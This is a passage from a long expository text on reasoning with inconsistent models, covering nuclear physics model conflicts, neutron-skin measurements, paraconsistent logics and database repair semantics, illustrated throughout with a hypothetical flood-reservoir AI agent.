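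At high resolution, the calculation put a large gap at 34 protons, which is not one of the traditional magic numbers. A gap there is expected when spin-orbit coupling is weak, because the level with 14 places stays nearly whole and fills at 20 + 14 = 34 protons. As the resolution fell, the two parts of that level moved apart and gaps appeared at 28 and 50. In one set of calculations, the distance between them grew by 80%, or by 52% when Ding and colleagues included more of the correlations between nucleons. Forces among three nucleons accounted for half to two-thirds of the growth. The levels at the lowest resolution closely matched those of a standard shell model fitted to experiment.

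The pattern also held for other realistic forces, though more weakly for some, and a separate calculation based on relativity gave a similar result. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be due to one particular starting point.

Neither the potential nor the ladder of single-proton levels is observable, so the low-resolution description does not correct a false prediction about 34 made by the high-resolution one. Heinz (2026), in a review of the method, explains that the transformation changes the potential and the states together, so that the measurable energies stay the same. For example, suppose a system has two basic states. The table lists the energy of each state on the diagonal and the strength of the interaction between them off the diagonal.

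| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | 0 | 2 |
| **State 2** | 2 | 3 |

In quantum mechanics, the energies that one could measure are the solutions of E(E − 3) = 2², which are −1 and 4. Now describe the same system using two suitable mixtures of the original states:

| | Mixture 1 | Mixture 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Mixture 1** | −1 | 0 |
| **Mixture 2** | 0 | 4 |

The measurable energies are again −1 and 4, but the interaction has disappeared. Whether the system has "strongly interacting parts" depends on what one counts as its parts, so no experiment could settle a disagreement between two physicists who used different tables.

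For a real nucleus, the equivalence is exact only if the physicist includes everything the transformation produces. Heinz notes that the transformation creates new forces among three or more nucleons, and that leaving them out changes the results. Physicists therefore check whether a calculated binding energy changes with the resolution. If it does, the calculation is missing something.

Ding and colleagues connected the shell model with realistic nuclear forces. Their result weakens the conflict that Abbas describes, because how strongly nucleons seem to interact depends partly on the resolution. But they did not derive the liquid-drop formula or reconcile the shell model with every other model of the nucleus. The formula's 12 MeV error for lead-208 is a disagreement with measurement, so changing the resolution will not remove it.

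### Conflicts of description and conflicts of prediction

Two models conflict only in description if someone can translate one into the other without changing any measurable prediction. They conflict in prediction if they imply different results for some measurement, even one nobody has made yet. The liquid drop and shell models conflict partly in description and partly in prediction.

Li and colleagues' two runoff models make conflicting predictions, but they are easy to mistake for two descriptions of the same river because they fitted the same record almost equally well. One model includes a hidden loss of water, and a hydrologist could find out whether that loss is real by measuring rainfall, evaporation and storage carefully enough. No measurement could decide between the two tables above, because they differ only in description.

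If two models describe a system differently but predict the same consequences for every action, the agent can use whichever is easier to compute with. A difficulty remains if the agent's goal refers to something that only one of the models contains. If the models predict different consequences, as P and S do for the flood, their disagreement can change which action is best.

The best test is to try translating one model into the other. If that works, the models differed only in how they described the system. The agent learns less from a failed attempt, because a translation may exist that nobody has found. For example, decades passed between the invention of the shell model and the work of Ding and colleagues.

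### The lead-208 measurements

Models of lead-208 also conflict in a way that no translation can remove, because they disagree about detector readings. In a heavy nucleus, the neutrons extend slightly further out than the protons, forming a "neutron skin". PREX-2, an experiment at the Jefferson Laboratory, fired electrons at lead and compared how often they scattered when their spin pointed along their motion and against it. The difference between the two rates, divided by their sum, is the asymmetry. It comes from the weak nuclear force, which acts mainly on neutrons, so it depends on where the neutrons are. PREX-2 measured an asymmetry of 550 parts per billion, with a standard error of about 18.

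Another experiment had measured lead-208's dipole polarisability, which is roughly how easily an electric field pulls the protons away from the neutrons. Reinhard, Roca-Maza and Nazarewicz (2021), in *Information content of the parity-violating asymmetry in 208Pb*, calculated both quantities with six families of nuclear models. With one exception, models that gave the right polarisability gave too large an asymmetry. The exception came within one standard error of both measurements, but its family did worse than the others on lead-208's binding energy and charge radius.

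This is less serious than it sounds, because even a perfectly correct model would come within one standard error of both measurements only about 47% of the time, if the errors are independent and normally distributed. Reinhard and colleagues thought several models offered a reasonable compromise. Witold Nazarewicz's advice, in FRIB's *Leaning into uncertainty* (2021), was to "hold your horses" until physicists understood the PREX result better.

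Reinhard and colleagues also refitted two of the models to both measurements. When they used the full experimental error for the asymmetry, the models hardly changed, because the measurement was too imprecise to constrain them much. When they gave the asymmetry more weight, one model's prediction moved close to the measured value, but the model became clearly inconsistent with the measured polarisability.

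They also predicted an asymmetry of 2,400 ± 60 parts per billion for calcium-48, which a sister experiment called CREX was about to report on. CREX measured 2,668, with an error of about 113. The gap is about two combined standard errors, so the new measurement made the puzzle somewhat harder.

The conflict was still open in 2026. *Precision Neutron Skins of 208Pb and 48Ca from Parity-Violating Electron Scattering* (Adhikari, Albataineh and colleagues, 2026), published in September, gives the full account of both experiments and compares the results with a representative set of popular models. Every model fell outside the region that should contain the true pair of values with 67% probability, and only a few fell just inside the 90% region. Most of the experimental error comes from the limited number of electrons counted, so a longer experiment could reduce it.

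In June, Noël, Heinz and colleagues (2026) reported the first calculations of the asymmetries from the forces between nucleons, in *Ab initio calculations of parity-violating electron scattering off 48Ca and 208Pb*. Using 38 versions of those forces, they found that the calculations disagreed with experiment by 1.9 standard errors overall, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time. From the same data, they inferred a neutron skin for lead of 0.187 femtometres (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres), thinner than the 0.278 reported by PREX-2. In their view, physicists had overstated the tension between the two skins. But no calculation reproduces the charge radii and the asymmetries of both nuclei.

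They argue that part of the overstatement arose because the earlier analyses combined a measured distribution of charge with a calculated distribution of neutrons. A calculation that makes one distribution too large tends to make the other too large as well, so subtracting one radius from the other partly cancels the errors. Replacing one of the calculated values with a measured one removes this cancellation and can exaggerate the disagreement.

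The reservoir agent could make the same mistake. P might overestimate both the rainfall and how much water the soil can hold, and still forecast the river well. If the agent borrowed only P's soil estimate, or corrected only P's rainfall estimate, its forecast could be worse than P's. Taking a few statements from a model is safe only if those statements are accurate by themselves.

Repairing the models is also difficult. One proposal strengthens part of the spin-orbit force, which thins the neutron skin of calcium-48 and hardly affects that of lead. But *Constraining neutron skin impurity in 48Ca and its relevance for the CREX-PREX* (2026) warns that the strength required can disrupt the order of the energy levels and the stability of the magic numbers. A physicist who adopted the proposal would give up some of the shell model's best results to explain two imprecise measurements. For now,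 it seems more sensible to use the existing models for the quantities they get right and put little trust in any of them on neutron skins.

### The case for piecemeal use

Piecemeal use means using each of several inconsistent models only where it has proved reliable. *What's so special about empirical adequacy?*, by the philosophers Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright, defends it most directly. A theory is empirically adequate if most, or the central part, of what it implies about observable events is correct. Many philosophers treat this as the minimum requirement for a theory, but Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright think it is the wrong requirement for most purposes. In their view, a model has to be right, or right enough, about the facts that the task depends on, and its other errors do not matter.

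They compare choosing a theory to buying a knife. Someone who needs to cut bread has no reason to pay more for a Swiss Army knife that cuts bread badly. They give the example of some business cycle models that assume all consumers are identical, which implies that nobody ever trades. That prediction is absurd, but the models may still be useful for studying how total consumption moves. They also cite the econometrician David Hendry, who prefers false forecasting models in fields where the true causes keep changing, because those models catch up quickly after a change.

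Their argument explains why a model's false predictions need not disqualify it, but it gives no reason to seek out contradictory models. *Model Pluralism* (2019) goes further and claims that scientists need several models for almost any aspect of a phenomenon. But models can be useful together without contradicting each other, like the road map and the geological map.

The main objection to using partly false models piecemeal is that users have to know in advance which of each model's predictions to trust, and the models do not contain that information. An empirically adequate theory would avoid this problem because all its predictions about its subject would be reliable.

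Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright accept that the problem exists, but argue that solving it with an adequate theory would take a lot of resources. They would rather rely on a model where it has long given good results, build prototypes, add safety nets and proceed with caution. Where lives are at stake, they say, people should check repeatedly, even with a well-confirmed theory.

This is good advice, but it only partly helps the reservoir agent, which lacks long experience with extreme storms and can't try out a flood on a prototype town. The agent can still limit its worst-case loss, since a partial or full release can lead to a loss of at most 35, while holding the water can lead to a loss of 100. It can also check P and S against something independent of both, such as gauges further upstream.

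Piecemeal use is easier for nuclear physicists than for the reservoir agent because they can usually choose a model from the question alone. They use the shell model for the spin of a nucleus, and they can use the liquid-drop model for a rough account of fission. The reservoir agent always has the same question, whether the river will flood, and both of its models apply to it. The agent has to choose between them based on the conditions, which are themselves in dispute. An overseer should therefore be more willing to accept piecemeal use when the choice of model depends on the type of question than when it depends on circumstances the agent has to judge for itself.

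Sometimes people can state a limit on use in advance. *Scientific Pluralism, Consistency Preservation, and Inconsistency Toleration* (Bueno, 2017) gives the example of the delta function, which Paul Dirac used in quantum mechanics. It is zero everywhere except at one point, yet the area under it is 1, which is impossible for an ordinary function. Dirac restricted it to certain expressions, mainly integrals, in which its only effect is to pick out the value of another function at that point. Anyone can check whether a calculation obeys this rule. Limits on a forecasting model are rarely as sharp, but an operator could at least forbid the use of S outside the range of rainfall over which it has been tested.

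### Four ways to respond to inconsistent theories

Bueno classifies the possible responses to inconsistent theories by whether they keep ordinary logic and whether they treat science as having one domain or many.

| | Many domains | One domain |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary logic** | Compartmentalization: apply each theory in its own domain, with no overlap | Information restriction: remove conflicting information until the rest is consistent |
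| **Paraconsistent logic** | Paraconsistent compartmentalization: let the domains overlap and tolerate the contradictions | Dialetheism: accept that some contradictions are true |

Piecemeal use is mostly compartmentalization. Bueno objects that some questions fall where the models overlap. For example, physicists need both quantum mechanics and relativity to work out what happens to quantum particles in a very strong gravitational field. A night that may or may not bring a heavy storm is a smaller example. Information restriction can discard something valuable, and the choice of what to remove can be arbitrary. Dialetheism has little support in practice, since Bueno finds no case of scientists accepting a theory because it implied true contradictions.

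His own tentative proposal follows scientists in restricting a theory to a domain where it causes no contradiction, as Bohr did with classical electrodynamics, and eventually finding a way to do without the troublesome part. For the reservoir, this would mean using P and S only within fixed limits for now and replacing them with a single better model later. Norton's content-driven control likewise leaves ordinary logic unchanged.

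Like Norton, Bueno objects that paraconsistent logic does not describe how scientists reason. Nobody had such a logic when Newton and Leibniz were developing the calculus. The objection matters much less for an AI agent, because its designers can choose its rules of inference.

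## Logics in which a contradiction does not imply everything

An AI agent's designers can choose from many paraconsistent logics, since any logic without explosion counts as one. The last step in the proof of explosion is disjunctive syllogism, the rule that B follows from "A or B" and "not-A". Four families of paraconsistent logic interfere with that step in different ways.

| Family | What happens to the last step |
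|---|---|
| Many-valued logics | B does not follow |
| Logics of formal inconsistency | B follows only if A carries a mark saying that it behaves consistently |
| Adaptive logics | B follows for the time being, but the reasoner withdraws it if A turns out to be contradictory |
| Discussive logic | B does not follow if "A or B" and "not-A" come from different sources |

### Belnap's computer

In 1977 the American logician Nuel Belnap published two papers about a computer that answers questions using information from several sources. The sources may disagree, and Belnap did not want a minor inconsistency in the data to lead the computer to irrelevant conclusions. As Omori and Wansing (2019), in *New Essays on Belnap-Dunn Logic*, explain, the computer gives each basic statement one of four values:

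- **True:** at least one source has said that it is true, and none that it is false.
- **False:** at least one source has said that it is false, and none that it is true.
- **Both:** the computer has heard both.
- **Neither:** the computer has heard nothing either way.

The values describe what the computer has heard, so "both" is a fact about its sources and not about the world. Michael Dunn, a student of Belnap's, had already found a simple way to extend such values to compound statements, which is to work out truth and falsity separately. "Not-A" counts as told true if A counts as told false, and the other way round. "A or B" counts as told true if at least one half does, and as told false only if both halves do. For "A and B" it is the reverse: told true needs both halves, and told false needs only one. Negation therefore swaps true and false and leaves the other two values alone. The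 rules for "or" and "and" give these tables, with the value of A on the left and the value of B along the top:

| A or B | true | both | neither | false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **true** | true | true | true | true |
| **both** | true | both | true | both |
| **neither** | true | true | neither | neither |
| **false** | true | both | neither | false |

| A and B | true | both | neither | false |
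|---|---|---|---|---|
| **true** | true | both | neither | false |
| **both** | both | both | false | false |
| **neither** | neither | false | neither | false |
| **false** | false | false | false | false |

An inference is valid in this logic if it never leads from premises that count as told true to a conclusion that does not. Let A have the value "both" and B the value "false". Then "not-A" and "A or B" each have the value "both". These are the premises of disjunctive syllogism, and they count as told true, but the conclusion, B, does not. The rule is therefore invalid, and the proof of explosion fails at its last step.

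In a manuscript in Omori and Wansing's book, Dunn recalls that he used to explain that step to students by saying that either A or B is true, and not-A rules out A, so B must be true. A student once shouted that A was the true one, since the proof had assumed it at the start, and Dunn decided that the student was right.

An overseer should be wary of one entry in the table for "or". If the sources conflict about A and nobody has mentioned B, "A or B" gets the value plain "true", because nobody has denied B. An overseer who saw only that value would not know that it rests entirely on a disputed report.

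The four values also don't show how much support each side has. If ninety-nine sensors report dry soil and one reports saturated soil, the value is "both", just as it would be for one sensor against one. New reports can move a statement from "neither" to "true" or "false", and from there to "both", but never back. An agent that ran for years without deleting old reports would probably label a great many statements "both".

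Four values are not enough when such computers report to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* describes a server that receives one report that a statement is true only, and another that it is both true and false. The server would need sixteen values to record every combination of the four possible reports.

### Priest's three values

The logic LP, or "logic of paradox", which Graham Priest published in 1979, has no "neither". Every statement is true, false or both, and an inference is valid if it never leads from premises that are at least partly true (true or both) to a conclusion that is only false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the tables, which come to this:

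| A | B | not-A | A and B | A or B | if A then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true | true |
| true | both | false | both | true | both |
| true | false | false | false | true | false |
| both | true | both | both | true | true |
| both | both | both | both | both | both |
| **both** | **false** | **both** | **false** | **both** | **both** |
| false | true | true | false | true | true |
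| false | both | true | false | both | true |
| false | false | true | false | false | true |

The row in bold shows disjunctive syllogism failing again. More surprisingly, it shows that modus ponens, the rule that takes us from A and "if A then B" to B, is also invalid in LP. In that row, A and "if A then B" are each both true and false, but B is only false. Modus ponens fails because ordinary logic treats "if A then B" as shorthand for "not-A or B", which makes modus ponens a form of disjunctive syllogism.

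One could keep Belnap's four values but accept a premise only if its value is simply "true". Omori and Wansing mention a logic of this kind. Disjunctive syllogism is valid in it, because if not-A is simply true then A is simply false, so "A or B" can be simply true only if B is. But an agent using this standard could not reason from any disputed statement, and at the reservoir the disputed statements are the ones that matter.

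### The price, and two ways to reduce it

People use disjunctive syllogism constantly, especially to find faults. If an engineer knows that either the gauge is broken or the river has risen, and then finds that the gauge is working, the engineer concludes that the river has risen. An agent that reasons in LP cannot draw this conclusion, even if no source has ever said that the gauge is broken. The agent loses the rule everywhere, and a paraconsistent logic provides no new inferences in return.

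The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares ordinary logic to Newtonian physics, which remains accurate for medium-sized objects. On this view, we can still use disjunctive syllogism for sudoku puzzles, tax returns and murder mysteries, where contradictions aren't a concern. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the reasoner can tell which subjects are free of contradictions, and an agent with two large models often can't.

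The loss is also smaller than it looks, because LP still allows the conclusion "B, or else A is contradictory" from "A or B" and "not-A". In the example, either the river has risen or the reports about the gauge conflict. To conclude that the river has risen, the agent needs a way to rule out the conflict, and the next two families of logics each provide one.

In the 1960s, the Brazilian logician Newton da Costa proposed that a logic should be able to express that a statement is "well-behaved", which his system C₁ does with the formula "not (A and not-A)". In *A Taxonomy of C-systems*, Carnielli and Marcos make consistency a basic notion, written ∘A and read as "A behaves consistently". They call the resulting systems logics of formal inconsistency. In these logics, A and not-A do not imply everything unless ∘A is added.

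The marker restores disjunctive syllogism. Suppose the agent has "A or B", "not-A" and ∘A. If B holds, there is nothing to prove. If A holds, the agent has A, not-A and ∘A, which together imply everything, including B. So B follows in either case. With enough markers, an agent can reproduce every inference of ordinary logic. It doesn't have to mark every compound statement separately. In C₁, for example, "A and B" behaves consistently if A and B do.

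But the logic doesn't determine which statements the agent should mark as consistent. If the agent has marked "the gauge is broken" as consistent and a reading from a second sensor then contradicts it, the contradiction implies everything until the agent removes the marker. The markers do help an overseer, who can read them as a list of the places where the agent assumed that its sources would not conflict.

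Adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens pioneered in Belgium, make this assumption by default. They have a core of rules that always apply, a list of abnormalities (usually contradictions) and a strategy for what to do when an abnormality appears. The reasoner treats every statement as consistent until it is forced to do otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with five premises in symbols, which could stand for the following:

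1. The soil is saturated.
2. The soil is not saturated, or much of the rain will run off.
3. Not much of the rain will run off, or the river will flood.
4. The river will not flood.
5. The river will flood, or the riverside road will stay open.

The agent might begin with lines 4 and 5 and conclude that the road will stay open. It then infers from lines 1 and 2 that much of the rain will run off, and from line 3 that the river will flood, which contradicts line 4. Although it has received no new information, the agent now has to withdraw its conclusion about the road, because that conclusion relied on there being no contradiction about the flood.

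Under a cautious strategy, the agent would also suspend its conclusions about the run-off and the flood. The five lines show only that there is a contradiction about the soil, the run-off or the flood, not that it is about the flood in particular.

Adaptive logic seems to describe methodically what a careful person does, and it loses very little when the information is consistent. Its weakness is that the agent may act on a conclusion before withdrawing it, and withdrawing the conclusion does not undo the action. For example, the agent may already have sent a repair crew down the riverside road. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, there may be no procedure that is guaranteed to confirm, in a finite number of steps, that a conclusion will not have to be withdrawn.

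### Keeping statements from different sources apart

Discussive logic, published by the Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski in 1948, is older than any of these systems. He based it on a discussion in which each participant is consistent but some of them disagree. A statement holds in the discussion if at least one participant asserts it. P and S fit this description well. According to P, "a flood is coming", which implies "a flood is coming or holding the water is safe". According to S, "no flood is coming". The last step of the proof needs both of these premises, and neither model contains both, so the conclusion that holding the water is safe does not follow from either model.

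Jaśkowski expressed this with the logic of possibility, translating "A holds in the discussion" as "possibly A". It can be possible that a flood will happen and also possible that none will, but it does not follow that everything is possible. If a participant such as P asserted "A and not-A" as a single statement, however, everything would still follow, because no possible situation fits that statement.

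This approach also has a drawback. If the reservoir is nearly full according to P and the rain will stop by dawn according to S, the agent can't join these statements with "and", although they do not conflict. Jaśkowski later defined a weaker "and", which amounts to "A, and somebody says B". It lets the agent combine the two reports without treating them as a single account.

Refusing to join statements is clearly right in some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a writer who believes each claim in their long, careful book but also believes that the book contains a mistake somewhere. Similarly, an agent with ten thousand sensor readings can have good reason to trust each one but no reason to believe that all of them are correct.

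### What the agent should do with the gates

Suppose a moisture probe in the catchment contradicts P by reporting that the soil still has room for water. "The soil is saturated" now has the value "both". The operator has also given the agent two rules:

- If the soil is saturated, release water.
- If the soil is not saturated, hold the water.

If "if" has its ordinary meaning, the agent can conclude nothing from either rule. The bold row of the LP table applies because "the soil is saturated" is both true and false, so the rule about releasing is at least partly true even if "release water" is false. The same is true of the rule about holding. Gates that receive no instruction normally stay where they are, so if they are closed, the agent holds the water by default, which is the action with the worst possible loss.

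*Relevance Logic in Computer Science* describes a 1976 proposal by Shapiro and Wand that an "if" statement in a question-answering system should work as a usable rule of inference. Relevant logics have a conditional of this kind. They rule out explosion by requiring the premises of an argument to have a real connection to its conclusion, and they do not define "if A then B" as "not-A or B". Instead, "if A then B" means roughly that B holds in every situation in which A does, including contradictory situations. Modus ponens is therefore valid even when A is contradictory.

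With this conditional, the agent infers from P's report that it should release water and from the probe's report that it should hold the water. Da Costa's C₁ and Jaśkowski's discussive logic also have conditionals that allow both inferences. Jaśkowski's is a special conditional that means "if some participant says A, then B". The agent, which previously had no instruction, now has two that it cannot carry out together.

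These logics do stop a contradiction from justifying every possible action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from Alan Weir about a political leader who believes that war is always wrong but has to enter one to save lives. It would be absurd for her to reason that, since she is already doing something she believes to be wrong, she may as well bomb civilians. A paraconsistent logic blocks that inference and stops the reservoir agent from proving that it should open every gate and flood the town. But it does not settle whether the leader should go to war or whether the agent should release the water.

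Somebody has to add a rule for disputed statements. The 2013 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry mentions Emmy III, a robot meant to cope when one of its sensors detects an obstacle and another detects nothing. A robot in that position could stop and look again. The reservoir's operator could write a rule such as "if the reports about the soil conflict, make a partial release". That may well be a good rule, but the case for it depends on how likely each report is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do, and truth values contain neither piece of information. The agent could still use the four-valued record to recognize when it has to make such a decision. Researchers have begun to connect language models to reasoners of Belnap's type.

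### Tolerating a contradiction without believing it

Using any of these logics does not require believing that the soil is both saturated and not saturated. The view that some contradictions are true, called dialetheism, is a claim about the world, whereas paraconsistency is only a property of rules of inference. The best-known candidate for a true contradiction is the sentence "This sentence is not true". If it is true, then it is not true, and if it is not true, then its claim is correct, so it is true. Someone who accepts that contradiction will normally want a paraconsistent logic, to avoid having to accept everything else. But most paraconsistent logics have nothing to do with dialetheism. Dunn wrote that he was not claiming that any sentence is both true and false, only that people often suppose or believe contradictory things.

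LP is the hardest of these logics to separate from dialetheism, because Priest is a leading dialetheist and the value "both" seems to mean "true and false". But one can also read that value as Belnap did, as a record of information. Even the dialetheist reading is less extreme than it first appears, because LP keeps the law that rules out contradictions. The formula "not (A and not-A)" always has the value "true" or "both", and LP counts both values as true. A dialetheist can therefore hold that every contradiction is false and that a few are also true.

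Dialetheism could apply to the reservoir in one way. "Saturated" is vague, and some philosophers treat borderline cases of vague words as true contradictions. Soil at 97% of capacity might then be both saturated and not saturated. An operator would do better to ask how many more millimetres of rain the soil can hold, because that question has a definite answer, which also helps in deciding how to set the gates.

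The logician Alfred Tarski doubted that changing the logic would make an inconsistent theory any more acceptable. He argued that such a theory must contain false statements, and that we don't want to accept a theory we know to be partly false, whether or not its contradictions imply everything. Carnielli and Marcos challenge the assumption that a contradiction must involve a falsehood. A simpler reply, for practical purposes, is that the reservoir agent can use P and S without accepting either as the truth about the river.

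Carnielli and Marcos also give an example of why a contradiction is worth recording. Someone asks two people whether Dick lives in Arizona. If they give the same answer, they may both be wrong, but if one says yes and the other no, the questioner at least knows that one of them is wrong. Similarly, the agent can tell from the conflict between P and S that one of their flood forecasts is wrong, several hours before the river level confirms it. If the agent restored consistency by deleting one forecast without recording the conflict, it would lose that warning.

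How much contradiction to tolerate also depends on what one does with a theory. *Scientific Pluralism and Inconsistency Toleration* (Šešelja, 2017) distinguishes accepting a theory from thinking it worth pursuing. In the early twentieth century, Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift seemed to conflict with the evidence that the Earth's interior is solid. Geologists still had good reason to work on it, because it explained a great deal and there were promising ideas about how continents might move, such as currents beneath them. A failed research programme mostly wastes time and money. Setting the gates according to P is a different kind of commitment, and a model's promise is not enough to justify it.

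### Agents that never find the contradiction

An agent that doesn't draw every consequence of its beliefs may never reach a contradiction. Gutsche's *A Closure-Based Semantics for Inconsistency Tolerant Agents*, presented at a workshop in July 2026, gives a formal model of such agents. In one example, a person pays €10 a month for a subscription that halves the price of everything, spends only €100 a year on purchases as a result, and believes that the subscription saves money. The purchases would have cost €200 without it, so the discount is worth €100 a year, but the subscription costs €120. The person's beliefs are inconsistent, but they never do the calculation that would reveal the contradiction.

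Gutsche's model separates the beliefs an agent has stored from the beliefs it can derive. A "closure function" takes any set of stored beliefs and returns everything that the agent can infer from it. The function has to satisfy three conditions:

- The result includes the original beliefs.
- Applying the function a second time adds nothing.
- Adding beliefs to the input never removes anything from the result.

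The function need not include every logical consequence, or even be correct. The standard models of belief describe an agent by the possible worlds it has not ruled out. They cover only agents that draw every consequence of their beliefs, so in these models an agent that believes a contradiction believes everything.

In a second example, Alice and Bob sort restaurants by price. Alice finds a certain restaurant cheap, and thinks that no restaurant is both cheap and expensive. She believes that Bob finds cheap whatever she finds cheap and, from experience, that she finds expensive whatever Bob calls cheap. Together these beliefs imply that the restaurant is both cheap and expensive by her own standards. But suppose she only asks how to classify the restaurant in her own terms, or how to translate her classification into Bob's. She concludes that it is not expensive and that Bob would find it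 cheap, and never translates Bob's classification back into her own terms.

This is probably a better description of present AI agents than any paraconsistent logic, since nobody has designed their inferences to be safe around contradictions. Their protection is fragile, because an agent with more time to think, or a new question to answer, may derive the contradiction it had missed. Gutsche treats this as a change in Alice's closure function, after which she has to revise her beliefs.

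An agent can also revise its beliefs without ever noticing that they were inconsistent. Gutsche cites earlier experiments in which artificial agents corrected their translations whenever communication failed. They always ended up with fully consistent beliefs, provided that each agent eventually used all its translations. Gutsche leaves the question of when this happens in general for future work. The reservoir agent may go decades without using its beliefs about record storms, so it could keep a contradiction in them for just as long.

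## Keeping contradictory information in separate parts

Alice avoids a contradiction by accident because she never translates Bob's prices back into her own terms. An agent's designers can give it the same protection deliberately by splitting its information into consistent parts and never letting it reason from all of them at once. Within each part, the agent can use all of ordinary logic, including disjunctive syllogism, which is invalid in many paraconsistent logics. Batens (2001) credits the logicians Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor with the first full version of this idea.

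### Repairs

A repair is a largest possible consistent subset of an inconsistent body of information. "Largest possible" means that adding back any of the missing statements would create a contradiction. Suppose the reservoir agent has stored three statements about tonight:

1. The reservoir is nearly full. (A gauge reports this.)
2. The river will peak at 6 metres. (P predicts this.)
3. The river will peak at 4 metres. (S predicts this.)

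It also has undisputed background rules. The river peaks only once a night, the town floods if the river rises above 5 metres, and the riverside path goes under water at 3 metres. Statements 2 and 3 conflict, so there are two repairs, one containing statements 1 and 2 and the other statements 1 and 3.

*Queries With Exact Truth Values on Concept and Role Atoms* (Bienvenu, Bourgaux and Kozhemiachenko, 2026) describes three common ways of drawing conclusions from repairs. Cautious inference accepts whatever follows from every repair, and bold inference accepts whatever follows from at least one. The strictest kind accepts only what follows from the statements that all the repairs share.

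| Conclusion | Strictest | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reservoir is nearly full | yes | yes | yes |
| The riverside path will go under water | no | yes | yes |
| The town will flood | no | no | yes |
| The town will not flood | no | no | yes |

Cautious inference accepts the conclusion about the path because 6 metres and 4 metres are both above 3. The strictest kind does not, because the repairs have no forecast in common. *Using ASP(Q) to Handle Inconsistent Prioritized Data* (2026) notes that cautious inference always accepts everything that the strictest kind does, and that bold inference always accepts everything that cautious inference does.

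Under bold inference, the agent can infer both that the town will flood and that it will not. It cannot join the two into one premise, so explosion does not follow. But it can still cite whichever forecast supports the action it prefers, so bold inference is a poor basis for permission to act. Suppose the operator forbids any action unless the agent can infer that the loss will be at most 35. Holding the water passes this test under bold inference, because it causes no loss if S is right. It fails under cautious inference, because the loss is 100 if P is right. A partial release and a full release both pass under cautious inference, which gives the agent no way to choose between them.

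Cautious conclusions can also be false, because a conclusion that follows from every repair is guaranteed to be true only if at least one repair is true. For example, if P and S both rely on the same mistaken rainfall forecast, the river may peak at 2 metres and leave the path dry.

The results also depend on how the agent divides its information into statements, even when the information is the same. Suppose P also reports that the soil is saturated. If the agent stores this as a fourth statement, both repairs contain it, and even the strictest kind of inference accepts it. But if the agent stores P's report as one statement, "the soil is saturated and the river will peak at 6 metres", the repair with S's forecast leaves out the whole report, and only bold inference accepts that the soil is saturated. Splitting the report makes sense only if P's soil estimates are reliable by themselves.

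### Databases and knowledge bases

The cautious approach came into use for databases in 1999 and for knowledge bases, which combine stored facts with general rules, in 2010. In a database, conflicts usually involve a key, a column or group of columns that should identify each row uniquely. If customer 17 has one row with an address in Leeds and another with an address in York, each repair keeps one of the rows. A cautious system confirms that customer 17 lives in England but not that the customer lives in Leeds.

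Bienvenu and colleagues give the example of a university knowledge base, which states that Ann heads the AI chair, that AI is a chair, and that Ann is an associate professor. Its rules imply that anyone who heads a chair is a full professor, and that nobody is both a full and an associate professor. The three facts contradict each other only when taken together, so removing any one of them gives a repair. All three repairs imply that Ann is a professor of some kind, so this conclusion follows under cautious inference. But no fact appears in all three, so the strictest kind of inference yields nothing about her. The contradiction could have a harmless cause, such as a delay in processing Ann's promotion after she took over the chair.

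The number of repairs can grow very quickly. If an agent has *n* independent conflicts, each between two statements, it can keep either statement from each pair. That gives 2 × 2 × … × 2, or 2ⁿ, repairs:

| Independent conflicts | Repairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

A computer that examined a million repairs a second would need about 36 years to get through all those in the last row, but it often doesn't have to. For example, an agent answering a question about tonight's river level can ignore a conflict about a customer's address. Questions are hard when their answers depend on many conflicts at once.

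Computer scientists measure this difficulty by how the work grows in the worst case. One repair that implies a bold conclusion is enough to confirm it, and one repair that does not imply a cautious conclusion is enough to refute it. Checking a proposed repair is usually quick, but finding the right one may be slow. The hardest problems of the first type are called NP-complete and the hardest of the second type coNP-complete, and no known method solves every case of either quickly. *ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics* (2026) summarises the results for three simple languages used to write a knowledge base's rules. Bold inference about a single fact is easy in two of them and NP-complete in the third, while cautious inference is coNP-complete in all three.

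Small changes in a database's design can matter too. *Getting to the Root* (2026) proves a result about cautious answers for one-column keys and shows that it does not extend to two-column keys, for which the problem is coNP-complete even if the questions have a very simple structure. All these results concern worst cases. An agent with two models and a few disputed quantities can list its repairs, but one that merges thousands of reports may have to accept approximate answers.

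Bienvenu and colleagues also compare repairs with Belnap's four truth values. An agent that accepts only answers whose value is plain "true" misses some answers that even the strictest use of repairs accepts. It also accepts some that even the boldest use rejects, because a four-valued reasoner can use two conflicting statements in the same argument, and no repair contains both. The four-valued method generally takes less computation, and for the simpler rule languages the work remains manageable as the amount of data grows.

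Treating all repairs as equally good wastes information when one source is more reliable. *A Rule-Based Approach to Specifying Preferences over Conflicting Facts* (2025) describes a system in which a designer writes rules about which of two conflicting facts to prefer, and the system then considers only the best repairs. The reservoir operator might write "if tonight's forecast rainfall exceeds anything S has been tested on, prefer P's river forecast". But preferences between facts don't fully determine which repairs are best. *Using ASP(Q) to Handle Inconsistent Prioritized Data* includes an example in which two standard definitions of "best", applied to the same facts and preferences, give different answers about whether a cautious reasoner should accept a conclusion. Under one of these definitions, the problem is also in a complexity class believed to be harder than NP or coNP.

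### Chunk and permeate

Keeping the parts completely separate is sometimes too strict, and would have ruled out the derivation of Planck's law. Priest and Brown (2004), in *Chunk and permeate, a paraconsistent inference strategy. Part I*, proposed a method that lets selected results cross from one part to another. It works as follows:

1. Divide the premises into consistent sets, called chunks.
2. For each pair of chunks, specify which statements may pass from the first to the second.
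3. Choose one chunk as the output chunk.
4. Work out what follows from each chunk by ordinary logic.
5. Copy the results that may pass into the chunks that may receive them.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, and accept whatever eventually appears in the output chunk.

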